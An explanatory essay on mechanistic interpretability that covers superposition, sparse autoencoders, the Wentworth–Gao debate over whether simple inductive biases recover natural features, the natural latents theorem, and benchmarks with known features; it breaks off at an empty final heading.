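# Do Simple Inductive Biases Recover a Neural Network's Natural Features?

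## What it means for a decomposition to find natural features

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does. Nobody chose those numbers with a meaning in mind. Researchers therefore start with a decomposition, which divides the network's activity or weights into parts they can study one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as carving a network "at its joints", and lists how to do this among the field's central unsolved problems.

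Any network can be decomposed in endlessly many ways. Researchers narrow the choice with simple assumptions: that few parts are active at once, that few parts interact, or that the network consists of modules. They disagree about whether the resulting parts are artefacts of the assumption or concepts that would also turn up with another method or in another network.

### Activations, neurons and features

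A network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations. A list of m numbers can be treated as a point in m-dimensional space. Current language models are transformers. For every word or word fragment, a transformer keeps a list of activations, the residual stream, to which each layer adds its results. Much of a layer's computation happens in a block called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The MLP multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of weights, passes each resulting number separately through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. A common function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers between the two multiplications are called neurons.

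A feature is a property of the input that a network represents and uses, such as "this text is in French". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word also applied to neurons, directions, the outputs of particular methods and steps in a computation, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Many researchers take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, and say the feature is more strongly present the further the activations lie along that direction. The activations are then the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, argue that this format suits neural networks because a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding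 AI from the Inside*, survey the counterexamples and treat the idea that features are directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

Some neurons stand for one feature, but others, called polysemantic neurons, respond to several unrelated ones. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in an image classifier that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

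The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by using overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. Three features share two neurons, and their directions lie 120 degrees apart:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

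If only the second feature is present, with strength 1, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). We read each feature back by multiplying the activations by the matching numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results, which gives −0.5, 1 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative readings into zeros, leaving the correct strengths of 0, 1 and 0. Three features therefore fit into two numbers without loss, although every feature changes the first neuron's value.

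The scheme fails when features are present together. If the first and second are both present at strength 1, each reads as 0.5. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel and the activations are (0, 0), so no readout of any kind can distinguish this case from an empty input. Superposition is therefore useful only for features that are rarely present together. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when the features were common, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, once each was absent 90 per cent of the time.

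If a network has more features than neurons, some neurons must be polysemantic (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, 2026). But neurons can also be polysemantic when there are enough of them for every feature. Shi and colleagues point out that two neurons will both respond to two orthogonal features if those features are rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Barez and colleagues therefore still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

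### Why the activations do not settle the answer

A researcher who sees the activations but not the three directions that produced them can describe the point (−0.5, 0.87) in at least three ways. It is one unit of d₂, or −0.5 units along the first neuron and 0.87 along the second, or, if the neuron axes are turned by 45 degrees, 0.26 units along one axis and 0.97 along the other. Each description reconstructs the point exactly, and each set of directions can do the same for every other point in the plane. Even knowing the right directions does not determine the strengths, because d₁, d₂ and d₃ add up to zero. Strengths of 0, 1, 0 and strengths of 1, 2, 1 therefore produce the same activations.

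Sometimes the network's own coordinates are arbitrary too. Elhage and colleagues note that multiplying a network's word representations by any invertible matrix, and the weights that follow by its inverse, gives an identical model with entirely different coordinates. Inside an MLP, the nonlinear function removes this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. This makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

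Choosing between decompositions that fit equally well requires a further assumption, such as a preference for descriptions that use as few directions per point as possible. If only one feature is ever present at a time, the points lie along three rays, and the true directions are the only three that can describe every point with a single term, so this preference finds them. But if every input contains exactly two of the three features, in varying strengths, the points spread over the whole plane. The true directions then need two terms for almost every point, as do any other three directions that surround the centre, so counting terms does not favour the true ones.

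Shi and colleagues review a mathematical analysis in which the standard sparse method recovers the true features only under strict conditions on how rarely those features occur. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats the parts that such methods find as one decomposition among several, and therefore as underdetermined accounts of the network's mechanisms.

### Three assumptions about structure

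An inductive bias, or prior, is an assumption built into a method that leads it to select some solutions over others that fit equally well. Activation sparsity is the assumption that few parts are active on any one input. This is somewhat plausible in advance, since most things that a text could be about are absent from most texts. Connection sparsity is the assumption that each part exchanges information with few others, however often it is active. Researchers can impose this by forcing most of a network's weights to zero. Modularity is the assumption that the parts form groups with many connections inside each group and few between groups. One training method that Sharkey and colleagues mention encourages modularity by assigning every neuron a position in an imaginary space and favouring connections between neighbours.

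All of these are guesses about how a network, or the world it learned from, is structured. In an exchange under the post *why not just train for interpretability*, Leo Gao and John Wentworth disagree about whether guesses this crude can lead to the right concepts.

A decomposition can satisfy an inductive bias such as sparsity without finding the natural features. Bricken and colleagues trained networks with activations so sparse that only one neuron could fire at a time. This made superposition impossible, yet the neurons were still polysemantic. To explain why, they consider a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires for A alone, the network predicts A's next word perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B,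 the network always guesses between two options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features.

### The sparse autoencoder

The most common way to apply activation sparsity leaves the network as it is and trains a second, small network on its activations. This is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder takes a list of activations h, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and applies ReLU:

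z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

The list z is usually much longer than h, and each of its entries is the strength of one latent. A latent is a unit of the SAE, which may or may not match a feature of the network. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of constants to make the following loss small on average:

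loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents' strengths multiplied by a coefficient λ that the researcher chooses. In the main experiments of Bricken and colleagues, h held the activations of the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model, training used 8 billion samples of these activations, and the dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

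In the toy example, when each feature appears alone at strength 1, a dictionary of d₁, d₂ and d₃ reconstructs every point exactly, with a penalty of 1 unit per point. A dictionary with four latents, one for each direction along each of the two neurons, also reconstructs every point exactly, but its penalty is 1 unit for the first feature and 1.37 for each of the others. The penalty is therefore lower for the true dictionary, even though both have the same reconstruction error.

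Researchers want to keep the number of active latents, known as L0, small, but small adjustments don't change that number, so it gives training no gradient to follow. They penalize L1 instead, which does change under small adjustments but makes the latents underestimate feature strength. If one latent points exactly along a feature of strength a, the loss is lowest when the latent's activation is a − λ/2. Researchers also fix each dictionary direction at length 1, since an SAE could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening its directions.

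The TopK variant drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest encoder outputs on each input, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses L0 directly. Shi and colleagues report evidence that too few active latents produce blends of features that tend to occur together, and that too many produce other kinds of blends.

### Circuits and ablation

Explaining a computation takes more than a list of its parts, so researchers look for a circuit, which is a set of connected parts that together carry out a behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The parts may be neurons, latents or larger blocks, and the connections represent information passing between them.

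Researchers test whether a part matters by ablating it, which means switching it off or fixing it at its average value, and measuring what changes. Ablation can show that a part with a clear interpretation matters little. In experiments by Gurnee and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues review, ablating one neuron that detected French text raised the loss of a language model with 70 million parameters by 8 per cent. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating such a neuron raised the loss by 0.2 per cent.

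### Natural features and how to test for them

Elhage and colleagues note that "cat" and "car" both seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not, even though all three are functions of an image. They also observe that the same features form reliably in different models. The term "natural feature" makes this intuition precise. It means a feature that does not depend on the choice of method, random start or model, and is therefore a model-independent concept. People may not have this concept yet. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold may rely on a chemical pattern that no chemist has named.

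Nobody has a list of a language model's natural features to check against, so the evidence is indirect.

| Test | What a good result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with known components | The method finds the right parts where researchers know them in advance, as in artificial data | That it also does so in a language model, whose features may follow other statistics |
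| Superiority to neurons and to random controls | The parts are more readable or more useful than what comes for free | That they are the right parts and not merely better ones |
| Stability when the dictionary grows | The parts do not depend on a size that someone happened to pick | That they are features, since a method can repeat one error at every size |
| Agreement between seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random start) | The parts are not accidents of one run | That they come from the network and not from the assumption that all runs share |
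| Agreement between models | The parts are not peculiar to one network | Whether the world's structure or merely similar training data produced the match |
| Simpler circuits | Fewer parts and connections suffice to describe a behaviour | That the network computes it that way, unless ablation confirms it |

Increasing the dictionary size is a hard test for SAEs because a larger dictionary often replaces one broad latent with several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting.

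Readability alone is weak evidence that a decomposition has found natural features, though it is the most inviting kind. Shi and colleagues describe a study in which Bolukbasi and colleagues showed people the sentences whose representations in the language model BERT scored highest along various directions. The annotators found a common pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for the model's own coordinates, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and only 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. Since random directions were as readable as the model's own coordinates, a readable part need not be one that the network uses.

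Dictionaries can be reproducible and still miss a natural feature, because what they learn depends on the text that supplied their activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did. Ten runs on the pretraining text could agree perfectly and all lack a good refusal latent.

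## The dispute over guessing the right concepts

In November 2025 John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, posted a dialogue called *why not just train for interpretability* on the forum LessWrong, in which he argues with two invented characters. One wants to build networks shaped like decision trees, which send each input through a series of simple tests. Wentworth answers that researchers have already tried this with random forests, which combine many decision trees and were popular in the 2000s. People who studied these forests closely often found some readable structure, but they could not tell what a forest's parts represented just by looking at it.

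The other character proposes sparsity, through a penalty on activations, a clustering step and a second penalty on the weights. Wentworth objects to both characters for the same reason. He holds that the world has a preferred ontology, a set of concepts into which it divides cleanly, and that networks trained on the world largely divide the same way. Anyone who picks an architecture or a penalty in advance is guessing the form of those concepts. He compares this to drawing a map of New York City without looking at the city or any existing map, getting it wrong, and then adjusting the drawing, still without looking.

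Wentworth agrees that the world contains a lot of sparsity. But an L1 penalty is only one convenient way to make something sparse, and he sees no reason to expect it to produce the right sparse thing. He also sees no reason to think that a particular architecture's activations are the right thing to make sparse. He thinks each of these details needs evidence that rules out the alternatives.

The second character reasonably replies that if natural concepts are convergent, as Wentworth himself believes, they should survive small errors in the method, so researchers could start from a near miss and improve it. Wentworth answers that a failed guess gives them too little to work with, because the result looks like a mess and they learn "just the single bit that you didn't get it".

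The difficulty of finding the right method depends on whether partly correct versions give better results. Suppose a method involves 20 yes-or-no design choices, which makes about a million combinations, only one of them right. If all the wrong combinations look equally messy, a researcher has to try about half a million on average. If the results improve a little with each correct choice, about 20 trials are enough.

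### Gao's reply

Leo Gao of OpenAI took the post as a veiled attack on work he had just published, but Wentworth answered that it had been in his drafts for a long time. Gao also argued that the evidence already rules out the strongest version of Wentworth's view, in which researchers must get many details right before making any progress. SAEs guess only that the right concepts are sparsely active, so by that view they should have found nothing of interest, because random sparse garbage would have been easier to find. Gao thinks SAE latents are imperfect but closer to the true concepts than neurons are.

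Gao's own work added a second guess, that the concepts also interact sparsely. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, 2025) describes models whose weights are mostly zero, and many of their circuits are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. Gao says that describing such circuits used to take a huge, tangled set of SAE latents. He concludes that anyone who believes in natural abstractions should at least try adding constraints slowly, checking each time whether the model becomes nicer or less nice. Another commenter had not tried sparse weights because they did not fit the commenter's picture of how networks compute, but thought the results might be better than expected.

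Gao argues, in effect, that feedback comes in degrees. This argument needs a measure of closeness to the true concepts, and "nicer" may not be one. A comment under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a post about a new SAE penalty that splits very frequently active latents into rarer ones, describes the danger. If the network really uses a feature that is active very often, splitting it moves the dictionary away from the network's features, even though interpretability scores may rise. The commenter was less worried about the standard sparsity penalty because it at least has a clear mathematical purpose, which is to give the activations a short description.

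Wentworth's analogy also has a weakness. As one reader of his post pointed out, the training data already provide a lot of contact with the world. A researcher who trains an SAE fixes the form of the answer, but the data determine tens of thousands of directions. This is more like choosing a map's symbols before the survey than inventing its streets. A badly chosen form can still ruin the result, but the researcher will notice when something doesn't fit it.

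### How hard to push a constraint

Even if the guess is good, someone has to choose how strongly to apply it. One commenter argued that a weak constraint leaves a network about as messy as before, while a strong one severely impairs it, and estimated that useful levels of sparsity make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Gao thought this too pessimistic because his team had focused on getting the method to work and had not tried hard to make it efficient. He doubted that it would ever match the leading training methods, but he thought a readable model 100 times behind the frontier, a gap he equated to one generation of GPT models, would still be very valuable for developing a theory of intelligence.

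The same commenter's argument suggests that researchers could tell a good guess from a bad one by how the constraint affects performance, without relying on readability. A constraint should hurt performance only if it interferes with learning the concepts the network would otherwise find. A correct constraint narrows the search and might even make training more efficient. The results need careful interpretation because inefficient code can also increase the compute a method needs.

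A commenter in the thread described one constraint that did speed up training. They had spent months building a language model of DNA that would be easy to interpret. DNA has two strands, and the sequence of one determines the sequence of the other, read in the opposite direction. Networks with this symmetry built in trained far faster than networks without it. The guess came from knowledge of the molecule, which is the kind of evidence Wentworth asks for.

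Many of the same model's neurons neatly matched known biological concepts. The builder had hoped to find one neuron for each of two well-known DNA motifs, CRP and FNR, which are palindromes 22 base pairs long, but unexpectedly found a group of neurons that were each active at one position in these palindromes. The model handled CRP well without having a single direction for it. The most helpful tool was a table of how similar the activations were at every pair of positions, which doesn't require a guess about what a feature looks like. The builder took this as support for the view that a method has no useful feedback unless it shows some of the activations' structure without presupposing it. Yet the builder had found the model's readable neurons through several months of trial and error, which Wentworth says will not work.

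*Weird Features in Protein LLMs*, apparently by the same researcher, applies the table of similarities to ESM-C, a protein model with 300 million parameters. In proteins made mostly of long spirals called alpha helices, activations seven positions apart resembled each other. Other researchers had found SAE latents in a related model that matched parts of this pattern, but a reader would have to find all of those latents to see the whole pattern. But the table does not show how the model stores a pattern, and some patterns may come from repetition in the protein rather than from anything the model has learned.

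### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Gao and Wentworth both argue as though there were true concepts to find. Wentworth's reason is the natural abstraction hypothesis. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* quotes his statement of the hypothesis, which makes two claims. First, for most systems, a small summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it. Second, many different kinds of learner learn to use roughly the same summaries, and these are the concepts that people use.

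Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, use a rotating gear as an example. Someone standing nearby may care about the gear's speed, which can be estimated from any small patch of its surface. Nobody tracks the exact thermal motion of one of its atoms, because noise soon washes out that motion's effects. Jenner and colleagues divide the hypothesis into separate claims, some of which could be true without the others:

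- Most learners use a subset of one fairly small stock of information.
- The abstractions in that stock are roughly discrete and do not blend into one another.
- A sufficiently general learner can acquire any of them. Someone who has never seen snow learns the concept after a few examples.
- People and machine learning models are both among these learners.
- Natural abstractions are functions of information that many parts of a system share.

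Discreteness matters most for decomposing a network. A patch of the gear reveals both the gear's speed and temperature, so it also reveals any weighted sum of the two. These sums are analogous to "cat plus car", and the hypothesis needs a reason to exclude them.

John Maxwell distinguishes the claim that there is one definitive set of abstractions from the weaker claim that there is a limited range of useful ones. The stronger claim implies that two capable models trained on similar data should share nearly all their concepts, while the weaker one implies that each model learns the ones its data and task require, so a particular model can lack a natural feature. *Reply To*, a LessWrong post, treats naturalness as a matter of degree, where a concept is more natural the more strongly the inductive biases of efficient learning algorithms favour it.

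### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when two agents' concepts must correspond. Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and assign the same probability to every combination of their values. Each explains the observations with an unobserved, or latent, variable, Λᴬ for Alice and Λᴮ for Bob. These are not the latents of an SAE. The two explanations may differ entirely even though Alice and Bob make the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever variable Bob uses.

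The answer depends on two conditions. A variable Λ meets the mediation condition if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Anything that X₁ reveals about X₂ then goes through Λ. The redundancy condition requires that either observation alone is enough to work out Λ:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Real cases meet this only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error by the entropy H(Λ | Xᵢ), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing Xᵢ. Zero bits means certainty, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Λ is approximately redundant if H(Λ | Xᵢ) is at most some small number ε for both observations.

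A natural latent meets both conditions. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, with two separate chunks of the gas as the observations. Either chunk alone is enough to estimate the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one chunk provides no further information about the other.

The central result is that any mediator M determines any redundant variable R. The exact case has a short proof. For any fixed value of M, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. But both equal R, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. Each value of M therefore allows only one value of R.

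If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is redundant. Bob's mediates by assumption, so it determines Alice's. The converse also holds. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since each trivially mediates between the two. Alice's variable can be a function of both only if it is redundant. Natural latents are therefore the only variables Alice can use that are guaranteed to be functions of Bob's. If both agents use natural latents, each agent's variable is a function of the other's.

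Wentworth and Lorell work through an approximate case with a coin whose bias is its probability of heads. Carol regards every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. She flips the coin in two successive batches of 1,000, X₁ and X₂. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly between the batches. R is the majority result of the first batch.

The first batch determines R, and the second nearly does. If the bias is 0.7, each batch will contain about 700 heads, give or take 15, so heads win both times. The second batch leaves real doubt about R only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6 per cent. The uncertainty is then roughly one bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits, or 0.058 by exact calculation. The theorem's error bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, or 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits, so knowing the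 bias leaves at most that much uncertainty about the majority result.

The majority result is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the batches. If the first batch contains 900 heads, the second will probably contain about 900 too, which nobody could predict from knowing only that heads won. The bias comes much closer to being a natural latent, since each batch provides an estimate of it accurate to within a few percentage points. But this depends on the batches being large. One flip reveals very little about the bias, so the bias is not redundant if each flip counts as a separate observation.

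Some pairs of observations have no exact natural latent. Suppose two fair coins are linked so that they match three times out of four. Seeing one coin never settles how the other landed, so the only latent that can be recovered with certainty from either coin alone is a constant, and a constant does not explain why the coins usually match.

### What the theorem leaves open

A trained network may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires two networks to make the same predictions, but networks that differ in size or training data usually make somewhat different ones. The networks must also agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂, and Bob's latent variables must explain the whole connection between X₁ and X₂. A network that has learned only part of that connection may not contain Alice's variable. The approximate version of the theorem allows only small errors in mediation and redundancy.

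Even if a network meets every assumption, the theorem shows only that Alice's variable is some function of Bob's, not that the function is simple. Jenner and colleagues made this objection to Wentworth's earlier results in 2023. They compare the problem to a scrambling function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled output contains all the original information, but nobody can read it. The DNA model is a milder example. A suitable function could recover the information about CRP from its activations, but a search for a single CRP neuron failed. Wentworth agreed completely with the objection and said it was the main thing he was working on, but the 2025 theorem is still only about information.

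The theorem does not determine which mixtures count as concepts either. Suppose the natural latent of a gear is the pair (speed, temperature). The pair (speed + temperature, speed − temperature) contains the same information and meets the same conditions. Jenner and colleagues object that the mathematics defines all the redundant information at once, without dividing it into separate abstractions. Sparsity is one way to choose between such pairs, as it is with a network's activations, so Gao's crude constraints might determine the choice that Wentworth's theory leaves open.

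Jenner and colleagues also point out that the results depend on the choice of variables. They imagine two particles on a line that are always on the same side of its midpoint. Either particle's position reveals the side, so this information is redundant. The redundancy disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Wentworth replied that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world. The critics were not convinced, because physicists often describe large groups of particles by their centre of mass. For text, or for the activations in one layer of a network, it is even less clear which division is right.

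Wentworth also conceded that some of his earlier theorems applied only at infinite distance, whereas a gear's speed matters a few feet away and not in another galaxy. He agreed that the finite cases were the important ones, and later said they had been harder than he expected. The error bounds in the 2025 paper partly address them. He also accepted that he had gone too far in saying it was basically proven that the summaries are small.

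No theorem yet shows that training leads networks to use natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an intuition that a system with limited capacity will tend to keep the smallest variable that still connects its observations. Jenner and colleagues worried about the lack of major experiments, and Wentworth could point only to fairly simple checks on networks that classify handwritten digits. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the field has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. For now, the case for natural concepts in language models rests mainly on interpretability experiments.

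### What each side should expect

Neither Wentworth nor Gao listed predictions for particular experiments, but their arguments suggest different results.

| Evidence | If failed guesses reveal almost nothing (Wentworth) | If crude guesses bring gradual gains (Gao) |
|---|---|---|
| Data with known components | The method recovers them only if its assumptions match the data in detail | The method recovers many even if its assumptions are only roughly right |
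| SAEs compared with neurons and random networks | SAEs have little advantage, and random networks yield similar latents | SAEs do clearly better than neurons, and random networks yield much less |
| Larger dictionaries and new seeds | The latents keep changing, or agree only because the runs share an assumption | A core of latents persists |
| Constraints on connections, modules or weights | Each constraint replaces one mess with another | Each good constraint makes circuits simpler, and ablation confirms them |
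| Neurons without a dictionary | Looking at the network first reveals structure that no penalty assumed | Neurons remain further from the true concepts than SAE latents |

Agreement between different models is less useful for deciding between the two positions, because Wentworth and Gao both expect the world's structure to lead different networks to similar concepts. If the features extracted from different models barely overlapped, Wentworth could blame the extraction method, and Gao could blame constraints that are still too weak. But if the overlap stayed small as the methods improved, that would be evidence against the natural concepts they are both looking for.

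## Sparse coding on images and on data with known components

Sparse dictionary learning is decades older than today's language models, and vision research gave the first sign that an assumption as crude as sparsity can find structure that nobody built in. Olshausen and Field's *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996) treats a small patch of a photograph as a weighted sum of components, each itself a small picture. Training adjusts the components to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty that grows when the weight is spread over many components. An SAE's loss has the same two terms, but an SAE computes the weights in one step with its encoder, while Olshausen and Field found them by an iterative search for each patch.

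The 192 components started with random values and were trained on 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. After about 400,000 patch presentations, most components had become short light and dark stripes, each with a definite position, angle and width. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex of mammals respond to stripes like these. On average, each component covered 1.1 octaves of stripe width and was 1.3 times as long as wide, compared with about 1.5 octaves and a ratio of 2 for the cells.

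The sparsity penalty has no term for edges, positions or angles. Principal component analysis, which uses another common assumption, that components are uncorrelated and at right angles to one another, did not produce localized edges. On photographs it gave patterns that filled the whole patch, and most of them did not resemble the receptive field of any known cell. It gave the same patterns for images whose phases had been scrambled to remove the edges, so its components reflected little about what photographs show.

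Olshausen and Field tried three sparsity penalties, including L1, with similar results. At least for photographs, this weakens Wentworth's objection that L1 is only one convenient penalty among many. The match with the visual cortex does not prove that the method found the right components, because if the brain also favours sparse activity, the match may come from that shared assumption. A firmer test used artificial images with known components, which were single pixels, gratings or overlapping striped patches, and the method recovered them in all three cases. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field extended the work to dictionaries with more components than the data have dimensions, which is how researchers use SAEs.

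### Why a method needs some assumption

Suppose two independent factors both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, each new axis mixes both factors, but the cloud looks the same, so we can't tell which axes are the true ones, however much data we have.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any set of independent continuous factors, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every other and leave the distribution unchanged. A method given only the data therefore cannot tell the original factors from the mixed ones. To recover the originals, it needs an inductive bias that matches the structure of the data.

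"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" reports on more than 12,000 models trained on seven image datasets with known factors, using six methods that add a penalty to encourage a model to separate the factors. The random seed and the strength of the penalty had more effect on how well a model separated them than the choice of method did, and nobody could have picked out the good models without the true labels.

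Sparsity can remove the ambiguity because very sparse data lie along separate rays rather than in a round cloud, as in the earlier example with three features.

### When a sparse description is unique

*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) gives conditions under which sparsity is enough to identify the true features. It assumes that each input activates at most k of m features. Its main condition is that two different sets of feature strengths, each with at most k nonzero entries, never produce the same activations. Given enough varied samples, any dictionary of m directions that reproduces every sample exactly, using at most k directions per sample, must then match the true directions except for their order and scale.

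The same example, with its directions d₁, d₂ and d₃, shows how the proof works for k = 1. Another dictionary of three directions might also describe one sample of each feature, using a single term per sample. Two samples could not share a direction, because they would then lie on the same line. Each sample therefore uses a different direction, which must be a multiple of d₁, d₂ or d₃.

For k = 2 the condition fails, because strengths of (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) give the same activations.

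Hillar and Sommer also give a reason not to judge a dictionary by its appearance. When researchers learned a dictionary from image patches that a random matrix had compressed to half their size, its components looked like noise. But the strengths were still those of the original sparse code, and correlating them with the uncompressed patches recovered the familiar stripes.

The theorem assumes exact reconstruction and does not show that training will find the right dictionary. Two later results deal with SAEs more directly. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that the true features minimize the SAE's loss if features are so rare that almost no input contains two of them, no two feature directions point partly the same way, and there are enough latents. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) covers the case where the number of features is unknown, but still assumes a limit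 on how many are active at once.

### Too few or too many active latents

Researchers who train an SAE have to choose L0 without knowing how many features are really active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) test the effect of a wrong choice in *Sparse but Wrong*. Their smallest test has five features at right angles. Each is present 40 per cent of the time, so two are active on average, and the first tends to appear with the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five perfectly. They then started a second SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features all tilted towards the first. When the first feature tended to be absent while the others were present, the latents tilted away from it.

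For example, suppose features A and B are at right angles, each has strength 1 when present, and half of the inputs that contain A also contain B. The SAE may use only one latent per input. A latent that points exactly along A has a squared error of 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, for an average of 0.5. A latent halfway between A and B has a squared error of 0.5 when A is alone and 0 when both are present, for an average of 0.25. Training favours the mixed latent because it reconstructs the data better.

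A larger test used 50 features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE learned every feature with an L0 of 11 and many of them with an L0 of 18, but with an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features. At an L0 of 5, the incorrect dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, lower than the true dictionary's 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, training moves the SAE away from the true dictionary even if it starts there.

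The successful run used 15 million samples. Hillar and Sommer's theorem would require about 450 billion for 50 features with exactly 11 active, so recovery can be much easier than the proofs suggest.

These results partly support both Gao and Wentworth. The dictionary got worse gradually as L0 moved away from the correct value, so a nearly correct L0 still gave a useful dictionary, as Gao expects. But researchers usually compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, which would have led them to reject the correct dictionary, so a nearly correct one helps only if they can recognize it some other way.

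Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring how much the dictionary's directions overlap, since latents that mix the same features point in similar directions. In the 50-feature test, the overlap was lowest at the true L0. They then trained SAEs on two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In both, the overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The latents also did best at roughly that L0 on more than 100 classification tasks. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

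The measure is more useful for ruling out low L0 values than for finding the best one, because the overlap in Gemma changed little over a wide range. There may be no single best L0, since at 750 some of Gemma's latents seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

### A benchmark with 16,384 known features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test that resembles a language model more closely than fifty independent directions do. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tend to appear together. Most belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can appear only when a general one such as "dog" is present, and features that share a parent exclude each other. Every feature is still a single direction, so the data meet the basic assumption behind SAEs.

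They trained five SAE designs, each with 4,096 latents, on 200 million samples. They matched each latent to the closest true feature and measured how well it detected that feature using the F1 score, which combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. A perfect detector scores 1, and the best design reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the true labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so a linear method could extract the information needed to detect them.

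The score covers only the features that some latent matched. With 4,096 latents, at least 12,288 features had no latent of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this shortage because they think language models also have more features than any SAE has latents. But because of it, we cannot use the result to separate the effects of a small dictionary from those of the sparsity assumption.

Matryoshka SAEs, which must also reconstruct the input using only their first 128 latents, then their first 512, and so on, produced the best detectors but poor reconstructions. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain the part of the input not yet reconstructed, had the best reconstructions but poor detectors. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the features into fewer dimensions, the matching pursuit SAEs reconstructed the data even better but matched the true features less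 well. Stronger correlations between features had a similar but milder effect on most designs, improving reconstruction and slightly lowering F1. Deeper hierarchies did not change the ranking of the designs.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a different ranking on the same benchmark. It measures the average similarity between learned directions and their closest true ones, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions would score about 0.15. TopK SAEs scored 0.64 with 20 active latents and 0.83 with 100. Matryoshka SAEs came last, with 0.31 and 0.38, although they still explained 77 and 84 per cent of the variance. The disagreement may come partly from the different measures. The training settings also differed, because *Sanity Checks* reused settings from its own synthetic data, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso adapted some of theirs to the benchmark. If such choices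 can move a design from first place to last on data with known components, there is reason to be cautious about interpreting a language model with a single SAE.

### Concepts that do not fit the design

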